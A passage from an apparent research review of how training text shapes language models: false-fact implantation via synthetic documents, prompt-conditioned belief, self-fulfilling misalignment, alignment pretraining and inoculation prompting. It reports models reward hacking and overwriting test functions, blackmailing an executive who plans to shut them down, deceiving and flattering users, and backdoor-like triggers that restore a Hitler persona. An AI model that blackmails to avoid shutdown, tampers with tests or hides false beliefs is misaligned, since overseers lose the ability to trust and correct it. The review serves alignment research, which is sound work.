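Probes have also shown how an implanted claim affects a model's other beliefs. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a 3-billion-parameter model's beliefs on related matters changed in the expected direction, but beliefs that should have stayed the same also changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones did not always change to fit the claim.

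### Changing who appears to be speaking

Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent credibility of the documents, with the earlier work on implicit meta-learning in mind. They asked Claude to change one feature of the documents and otherwise revise them as little as possible. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all such names. Belief was about the same in all three. A fourth version replaced the technical terms with lay language, and belief fell on some tests. That revision also made the documents more generic, so the drop may not reflect a loss of authority. The drop was largest on a test with highly technical wording.

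Models believed a false claim substantially more when the training documents stated it more directly and agreed more closely with the universe context, which describes a world where the claim is true. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. When asked before synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

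The random tags affected how strongly a model internalised a claim, but the names of real institutions did not. One reason may be that each tag was a fixed string whose claims were always right or always wrong across a thousand training examples. The names in the synthetic documents vary, and the model may never have seen statements attributed to Stanford consistently conflict with other text.

The comparison also included only respected, unknown, and missing names, with no source that had a record of error. If models mainly learn to discount sources with such a record, as one of the tag experiments suggested, they would not discount an unknown institution.

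The number of documents could also have hidden an effect of the names. The tag effect was small, and the researchers detected it by comparing hundreds of aliases over 20 runs. With tens of thousands of documents for a single claim, belief in the more plausible claims had already levelled off on the direct questions. If removing the names had halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents would have worked like 20,000, and the results on those questions would hardly have changed. The result is good evidence that SDF doesn't need credible names to work, but it doesn't rule out that they modestly increase each document's effect.

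In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and had been added to training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. A rational reader would have learned nothing from a document with either notice.

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
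|---|---|
| Well-known, invented or no named sources | No clear difference |
| Lay language instead of technical terms | Lower on some tests |
| Notice that the document is synthetic and false | Lower for egregious claims only |
| The same notice, with the false parts identified | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend the claim is true | No longer believed once the instruction was gone |

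When the researchers asked the models directly whether documents with these notices were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false. Being able to judge the source at inference did little to limit what the models learned in training. Slocum and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to recognise the falsehood during training or recognised it and internalised the claim anyway. Neither would be surprising, because even a notice the model understands may have little influence on its state several hundred tokens into an article about cakes.

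The instruction to pretend did prevent the belief. The researchers trained the model on chats in which the system prompt gave the false universe context, labelled it false, and told the model to act as if it were true. After they removed the prompt, the model answered truthfully. They think the updates mostly affected a part of the model that handles role play and left its ordinary way of answering unchanged. The prompt also spelled out the claims, which made the replies easier to predict and the updates smaller. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the claims and did not prevent the belief. The instruction to pretend was less effective in document form.

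### When the source is still visible

A model can see the source of a prompted claim when it answers, but not the source of a claim implanted in its weights. This probably explains why the prompted models in the study by Slocum and colleagues abandoned the false claims under scrutiny. When told to rely on their own beliefs, they could separate what they had read in the prompt from what they already knew.

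Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this difference through training. SDF requires new finetuning for every set of claims, and they wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false claim in the tag, its answer or reasoning almost always mentioned where the claim had come from.

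Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model on documents about many different facts. Some training examples put a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that treats it as true. Others use true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. The loss covers only the document. The training data also includes ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's own answers. The researchers tested the model on facts it had not been trained on.

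The paper's main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the prompt, even in the reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1. These figures may include some answers that did cite the prompt, because elsewhere the paper reports that the share without any citation was about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000.

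The model had not been trained on documents about these new claims, so the training had changed how it treats a source in its prompt. This probably happened because every training document asserted its fact as established knowledge, and the researchers had filtered out any that mentioned the tag. Predicting such text well means asserting the claim without mentioning its source. The researchers did not have to teach the model that the tag was trustworthy, and most of the facts in the tag were false.

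Putting a claim in context therefore doesn't ensure that a model will take the claim's source into account. Doing so is a reasoning disposition, and ordinary training on documents can weaken it for claims that are new to the model. Training might also strengthen it, but this experiment did not test that.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal state in a middle layer would lead it to produce, and counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false" or "incorrect". In the original model, the average count was 0.534 just after a false claim in the tag and 0.007 just after a true one. In the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF, it was 0.013 after a false claim and 0.010 after a true one.

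This suggests that the model had stopped registering the claim as false, rather than only learning not to report it. But the training also reduced the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. So the model registered falsehoods less throughout the system prompt, and hardly at all inside the tag.

Ordinary SDF had a worse side effect of this kind. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned model and 0.343 across 25 models that had each trained on documents about a single false fact. Training on confident documents about things that don't exist seems to make a model more credulous about other invented things.

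### Where source attribution survives

The trained model still cited the prompt far more often when it had a practical task, such as debugging code, than when it answered questions about the claim's consequences. It also tended to cite the prompt for events after its knowledge cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knew nothing else about such events, so the prompt was the obvious source. Rewriting the claim as a news article or policy document also increased attribution, cutting the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing it from 0.77 to about 0.4.

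A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept citing the prompt much more often. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of this model's apparent belief is compliance with text it still attributes to the prompt. The researchers expect that belief could become harder to instil in more capable models, which have stronger prior knowledge and may be better at noticing when a claim conflicts with it.

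Models also maintained prompted claims less often than implanted ones when a user pushed back. The user asked about the claim, questioned the answer, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false claim after both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%. Models trained by ordinary SDF on the individual claims did so more often than either. They also maintained the false claim more often when a question assumed the true version, which required them to contradict the user.

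Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model acted on a false claim without naming the prompt as its source anywhere in its answer or reasoning, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the model cited the prompt even less often on questions unlike those used in training. The belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests, and the share of claims that survived push-back rose from 47% to 55%. But the model did slightly worse than before on the questions that presupposed the true version.

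The reward was nearly the same as the main measure, so that measure is less trustworthy after training. A model can earn the reward by believing the claim, or by no longer mentioning the tag while still treating the claim as something it was told. Training had easily produced such shortcuts in earlier attempts. In one, the model scored a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning.

The Jacobian lens gives some independent evidence, because the researchers did not train against it. After reinforcement learning, it showed little sign of falsehood in the model. But the model more often gave up claims under push-back when the lens showed more words like "false" for them, which suggests that it still distinguished between claims to some extent. After such training, reasoning that doesn't mention a source is poor evidence that the model no longer retains information about that source.

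These results all concern claims about the outside world, but the researchers also tested a claim about the model's own situation. They used an existing scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. They told the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, that the scenario was a real deployment and not a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with this claim in the tag, in 13 with the same text in the ordinary system prompt, and in 13 without the claim. It seldom called the scenario a test in the first place, so there was little suspicion for the claim to remove. Sutradhar and Roger do not say that the model believed the claim, since its behaviour alone can't show whether it did or was only going along with what it was told.

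## Documents that describe how AI models behave

Training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F changes its answers about cakes, but it doesn't change how cakes bake. When a claim is about the model itself, training acts on what the claim describes. If a model trains on documents claiming that it exploits loopholes, and then exploits more of them, the documents have become more accurate.

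A good deal of the text about AI on the internet concerns machines that deceive people or seize power. Researchers speak of self-fulfilling misalignment when such text makes a model behave in those ways. (Misalignment is conduct that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend.)

### Reward hacking, discussed but not demonstrated

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, and describe the results as preliminary. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example when a program tampers with its own tests.

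Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents using the usual SDF method. In one set, Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". In the other, it follows the user's intent and never reward hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length, but neither contains an example of a model doing it. The researchers trained one copy of each model on each set, using pretrained models of several sizes and a Haiku model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

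They then gave the models tasks that invited corner-cutting, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone with reported faults. Another model judged the responses and checked whether the reasoning before them was about maximising reward.

| | Before | After the "always" documents | After the "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
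| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The absolute rates of reward hacking mean little, because some of the judge's criteria were so loose that a harmless answer in pretentious language could count as reward hacking. The differences between columns are more informative, and they mostly went in the same direction in the other models, with two exceptions. The "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often strayed from the task anyway.

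The documents were still false after training. A model trained on the claim that it always reward hacks did so in less than 10% of its responses, and a model trained on the claim that it never reward hacks did so in about 3%.

The effect extended to other kinds of behaviour. The researchers gave the Haiku models a short course of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. Afterwards, the "always" model was more deceptive than the model trained on neither set of documents, and it matched its political opinions to the user's more often. In coding problems, it tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, while none of the other models ever succeeded.

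More realistic training removed most of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on sample conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both methods eliminated the extra tampering with tests, and all but one version eliminated the extra deception. In that version, deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

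Subtler effects persisted but were weaker. The "always" models still hacked slightly more after every kind of training, though some of these differences may be noise. The "never" models still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. Hu and colleagues think supervised training erases more because its examples come from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produces.

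A behaviour that seems to have disappeared may still affect later training. In a further experiment, supervised training reduced reasoning about reward to a low level in all the models. The researchers then trained them in an environment that accepted both reward hacks and honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, but those previously trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. This resembles the result of Berglund and colleagues' film review experiment, where a description of Pangolin had little effect on behaviour at first but a large effect once reinforcement learning rewarded what it described.

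### Aligned and misaligned AI in pretraining text

Hu and colleagues added their documents in one block at the end of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI from the beginning. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and training as an assistant.

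The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. They trained another on text filtered with a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the aligned option in one model's documents and the misaligned option in the other's.

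The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI. They took 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about scenarios like the one in each question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

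The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows the results on the article questions after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
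| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned documents only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned documents only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also worked on the textbook questions. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained with aligned documents throughout was 36 percentage points before post-training and 22 after. With a prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was about 24 points.

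This is a fairly mild test of whether the effect survives post-training. The post-training used 2.15 million sample conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. The researchers think this mismatch explains why the model trained with aligned documents throughout got slightly worse. They did not try the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers use.

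Documents added only in the last billion tokens of training had a larger effect on the pretrained models than ten times as many documents spread throughout training. A rational reader would draw the same conclusion from the same documents in any order. The result of gradient training can depend on the order, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous ones, and later training can overwrite earlier training.

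Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents, and they have no explanation for that. Each condition had only one training run, so it is too early to conclude much from this result. When the misaligned documents came only at the end, the model remained more misaligned than the ordinary one after post-training.

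A further doubt is that the documents resemble the test questions. The documents narrate an AI making the same kind of choice as the test requires, whereas Hu and colleagues kept demonstrations out of theirs. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect comes from this similarity. The textbook questions partly address this objection, though they share the two-option format and cover similar risks.

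Tice and colleagues have some evidence that supports the commenter. They also tried fiction about good AI characters, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion written into it. These stories had about 880 million tokens, more than the synthetic documents they replaced in midtraining, but reduced misaligned answers much less. The researchers think that fiction may contain too much plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalise from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions.

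### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

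On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on aligned documents scoring best and the one trained on misaligned documents scoring worst. The differences were smaller than in the original work, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

This order did not hold in the chat tests, which included conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use that tended to elicit deception, and a scenario that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on all but two tests. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model that had skipped the stage.

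In the agentic tests, where models carry out tasks with tools, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. One set consisted of coding problems that models could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another.

OpenAI describes these as early negative results and says that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that other kinds of document might work better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's principles improved conduct in scenarios unlike the documents, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The two results are compatible if the effects of documents last longer when later training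 encourages the same behaviour.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of later training that pushes the other way. The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages under a charter that specifies which crew to choose and never mentions cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether the charter or cost mattered.

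When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without the conflicting examples.

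By the behavioural definition of belief, this model believes when it talks, but not when it works, that it follows the charter. The documents had left it with a description of itself that was no longer accurate. In a reinforcement-learning experiment with a similar result, another model often discussed the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

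Describing a behavior also had less effect than demonstrating it, as Meinke and Evans had found on a small scale. The documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that the finetuning never exercised. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying these rules with documents that only said dispatchers apply them.

### Poor evidence that becomes a correct description

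In the example of the ten commissioned articles, it was already settled before anyone read them whether the model tells users when it is unsure. A reader first thought there was a 20% chance that it does. She raised her estimate to 27% after learning about the articles and that the developer had commissioned them.

Now suppose the developer trains the model on the articles. Suppose also that this instils the trait 70% of the time in a model that lacks it, and never removes it from a model that has it. The reader's probability for the trained model is then

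0.27 + 0.73 × 0.7 ≈ 0.78

If she had ignored the articles as evidence, she would have started from 20% and arrived at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76.

| What the reader takes into account | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|
| Neither the articles nor the training | 20% |
| The articles, as evidence about the untrained model | 27% |
| The articles as evidence, and the training | 78% |
| The training only | 76% |

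The articles provide very little evidence about the model as it was when the writers produced them, but in this example training on them changed the model a great deal. Rational discounting corrects for the articles' weakness as evidence, but not for their causal effect on the model. For the untrained model, it lowers the reader's confidence from 99.9%, which she would have reached by trusting the articles, to 27%. For the trained model, it lowers her confidence from almost 100% to 78%, and giving the articles no weight at all would lower it by only two more points.

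The model itself is in a similar position. Suppose a user asks the trained model about a drug dose, and it replies that it isn't sure. The user then shows it the developer's order for the articles. A model that reasons well will conclude that the articles were poor evidence about its earlier self, but reaching this conclusion doesn't reverse the updates to its weights. If someone asks about another dose in a new conversation without mentioning the articles, the model will answer as it would have before.

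The model could also take the discount too far, reasoning that it probably lacks the trait because its only grounds for claiming it are commissioned articles. It would then put the probability at about 27%, when the right figure is 78%. Training on those articles may have given it the trait, even though they failed as evidence for it. Its behaviour in tests would be much better evidence than anything written about it beforehand.

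The 70% is invented for the example. The real figure depends on the training, not on anything that could be worked out from the developer's motives, and the experiments suggest that it varies enormously. Documents claiming that Claude always reward hacks changed the rate of reward hacking by a few percentage points. Documents about the charter changed conduct a lot, until 164 examples moved it back. The early misaligned documents used by Tice and colleagues may even have made the final model less like the AI they described.

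A developer could be open about the origin of its documents and still expect them to influence the model. A commenter in the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* recommends telling the model that such stories are synthetic, and doubts that this would make them less effective. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues partly support this, because notices that a document was false reduced belief only in the least plausible claims.

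Discounting a document can change a model's behaviour when that behaviour depends on a conclusion the model reaches at inference. One of the "always" models wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to maximise the reward "by any means necessary", and then planned clickbait headlines. If it had reasoned that this goal came from a fictional document, it might have planned something else. But part of the documents' effect did not need written reasoning. When Hu and colleagues made the models answer political questions immediately, which left no room to work out a discount in writing, the "always" documents still made them more sycophantic after some kinds of training.

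### Belief, imitation or a change of topic

How far discounting the documents could reduce their effect on a model's behaviour depends on why they have that effect. The model may have come to believe something about itself and act on that belief. It may instead be imitating a character. When a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, it would then draw on whatever its training data contained about AI assistants. Or the documents may only have made certain topics, or a certain tone, more prominent in everything the model writes.

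The last of these explanations is the easiest to test. Words about reward hacking and machine learning were about equally common in the two sets of documents that Hu and colleagues used, yet training on them changed behaviour in opposite directions. Neither mere exposure to the topic nor the general loss of ability that the researchers noticed after training can account for that. The "never" documents also mentioned maximising reward, since they claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. After training on them, the largest model reasoned about reward more often because of the topic, but hacked less because of what the documents claimed about it.

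Tice and colleagues also ran personality tests on their pretrained models, and the results fit poorly with a general change of tone. The aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, including agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

The topic of the documents seems to matter most in OpenAI's chat results. Documents describing aligned AI and documents describing misaligned AI both tended to improve behaviour. OpenAI suggests that either kind may have made alignment more salient to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more readily from reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the comparison model trained on no extra documents, so 340 million tokens about an unrelated topic such as gardening might have improved behaviour as well.

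Belief about oneself is much harder to separate from imitation, because in both cases the model behaves like the AI in the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the imitation account, in which pretraining teaches a model how an "AI assistant" behaves. It concludes that later training on ordinary conversations can't correct a model that starts out imitating an assistant that only pretends to be honest, because an honest assistant would give the same replies in those conversations.

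Tice and colleagues used documents about AI systems in general, and their prompt told the model that it was an AI. Their result therefore doesn't require the model to hold any belief about itself in particular. They also trained a model on stories about a virtuous character with a made-up label. When they prompted this model with "You are" and that label, it gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model. But they had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which by itself reduces misaligned answers, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that documents can shape any role a prompt assigns.

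Hu and colleagues used documents that describe Claude by name, so their models could have applied the claims to themselves. Showing that they did would have required a comparison with documents about another company's model. The documents also claimed that reward hacking is always the most efficient way to maximise reward and that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable to it. Neither claim is about Claude's character. A model that accepted them might hack more because it expected hacking to earn more reward, whatever it believed about itself.

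Kutasov and colleagues come closest to distinguishing between the explanations. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its conduct depended on which character it was playing, as the imitation account predicts. They also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about AI characters who follow Claude's principles. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not about the tested situations.

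The researchers also found that models trained on documents about Claude's principles answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and more capable model. So a model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself, much as a man with amnesia can read about his own medication and not take it because he doesn't realize it is his.

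If stories about other AI characters can change a model's conduct, a model that checked claims about itself would solve at most part of the problem. It could review everything it had learned about Claude, correctly discount whatever its developer had commissioned, and still behave like the characters in stories that were not presented as being about it. Discounting would not help with those stories, because fiction offers no evidence about the model to discount.

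## Training text that states its own reasons

Developers can also state the reason for a training text in the text itself. Slocum and colleagues found that a notice that a document was false did little to stop models from believing it, but an instruction to pretend did stop them. Work on inoculation prompting, a technique that two groups published in October 2025, helps explain why some such statements change what a model learns.

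When training data teaches something useful along with an unwanted behaviour, the developer can add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model as usual, and remove the instruction afterwards. The model shows less of the unwanted behaviour than if it had been trained on the same answers without the instruction.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) finetuned three copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they told one copy that it always responds in Spanish and another that it always uses capitals, and they gave the third a neutral prompt. They then tested all three on other questions, with a prompt that asked only for concise help.

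| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Each instruction removed the trait it named and left the other mostly intact, although the two traits always appeared together in the training answers. The first result fell from 75% to 35% when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

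The researchers also tested a more serious case, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can cause this. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code but showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. A closely matched prompt that mentioned writing code, but not errors, gave no protection.

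Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward hacking in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the exact value the visible test expected. They counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Two of the four inoculation prompts they tried left the model better at writing correct solutions than it was before training. They think it could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions.

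The method fails in several ways:

- Small changes of wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers, but "respond as if" worked much less well.
- The instruction has to name the right behaviour. Telling the model to praise the user reduced its praise, but it still agreed with wrong answers.
- Related traits can disappear together. In one test, an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning empathy as well, probably because playful answers tend to be warm.
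- Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

The developer must also know what the unwanted behaviour is before training starts. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they checked more likely to misbehave when someone asked them to.

### Surprise and overlap

In the output-layer formula, one update raises a token's score on a later question by η(1 − p)(h·h′). An instruction, like a heading on a document, can shrink this rise by making the token less surprising, which raises p, or by reducing the overlap with ordinary questions, which lowers h·h′. The table shows the rise for a token that begins a Spanish answer, with η = 0.5 and invented values for p and h·h′.

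| | Spanish unexpected (p = 0.02) | Spanish expected (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar states (h·h′ = 0.9) | 0.441 | 0.09 |
| Less similar states (h·h′ = 0.6) | 0.294 | 0.06 |

A drop in overlap alone could not easily explain the results with Spanish and capitals, because it would weaken the learning of both traits. Surprise can explain the difference, since an instruction to respond in Spanish makes Spanish expected but leaves capitals as unexpected as before. This explanation is rough, because a Spanish word in capitals carries both traits at once. Overlap may also play some part, because in GPT-4.1 the instruction about Spanish weakened the learning of capitals too.

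Wichers and colleagues propose a similar formula for whole training runs. If T measures how strongly a model shows a trait, then

change in T without the instruction = k(T in the training data − T that the instruction elicits before training)

where k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose the trait appears in 90% of the training answers. If the instruction already makes the untrained model show it 80% of the time, training has only 10 percentage points left to add. Without the instruction, a model that starts at 5% has 85 points to go. The difference in brackets corresponds roughly to surprise, and k to overlap.

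In a test with eight traits on GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1, so nearly all the protection came from reduced surprise. Across the main settings, prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

The formula fits the cheating experiment less well. None of the inoculation prompts made the Qwen base model cheat before training, so with k = 1 the formula predicts no protection. The prompts may have made cheating more likely without it showing up in the model's answers, or k may have been well below 1. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt wasn't enough by itself. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts also often failed to elicit bad advice or emergent misalignment from models that had not yet trained on it, perhaps because the models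 refuse harmful requests.

### When the behaviour returns

If an instruction doesn't make the behaviour probable under the model, the updates stay large, and they have the most effect on states similar to those in training. In the example above, a token with p = 0.02 gains 0.49 on a prompt that produces the same state as the training text (h·h′ = 1). The model may then behave well on ordinary questions but badly whenever a prompt resembles the instruction.

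Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in several settings. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave this answer at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100% in the models they analysed.

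Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought the persona back, though the rate varied widely between models. Another inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, worked better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back after it was used.

A stated purpose can act as a trigger in the same way. Earlier work found that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security course. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions. But when they framed the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

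They also tested whether the problem is smaller when the training answers are less surprising. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for false answers. When later given the same instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under that instruction, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of harmless and opposite prompts. Training on self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across a range of training sets for those two models, misalignment under harmless and opposite prompts increased with the loss on the training data, which directly measures surprise.

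Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured something close to overlap. They trained Qwen models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. For a range of other prompts, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the training examples. This similarity predicted how much misbehaviour each prompt brought back, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.67.

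In a second test, on capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These results are what we would expect if updates mainly affect states like those in training, but they don't prove that similar states cause the behaviour to return.

Two other papers from 2026 used specially trained tokens in place of ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* placed a "quarantine" token in the training prompts. Restoring the token raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training, and from 17% to 37% on other questions. Prompts that negated the instruction often still produced the behaviour, so the token mattered more than the meaning of the surrounding sentence.

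*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) aimed for a label that ordinary typed text could not imitate. None of 1,040 typed system prompts put Qwen into the internal state that the label produced. In a test of cheating on programming problems, the training prompt stopped triggering cheating in two of three models, but typed descriptions of the cheating still triggered it in two models.

### Whether the model excuses the behaviour

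These results could mean that the model uses the reason given for the bad behaviour and so doesn't treat the behaviour as evidence about the assistant. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar, that the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt explains away the ill intent a model would otherwise infer from the data. Some evidence supports this. The prompt also reduced misalignment after training on merely odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and the matched prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

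But other results are hard to explain if the model was excusing the behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was instructed to love owls and then wrote lists of random numbers. A second copy trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Telling the second copy during training to hate owls prevented the increase, although this instruction gives no excuse for liking them. Telling it to love birds, which comes closer to an explanation, did not prevent the increase. Tan and colleagues think the instruction has to mention owls, perhaps because the word makes certain numbers more likely.

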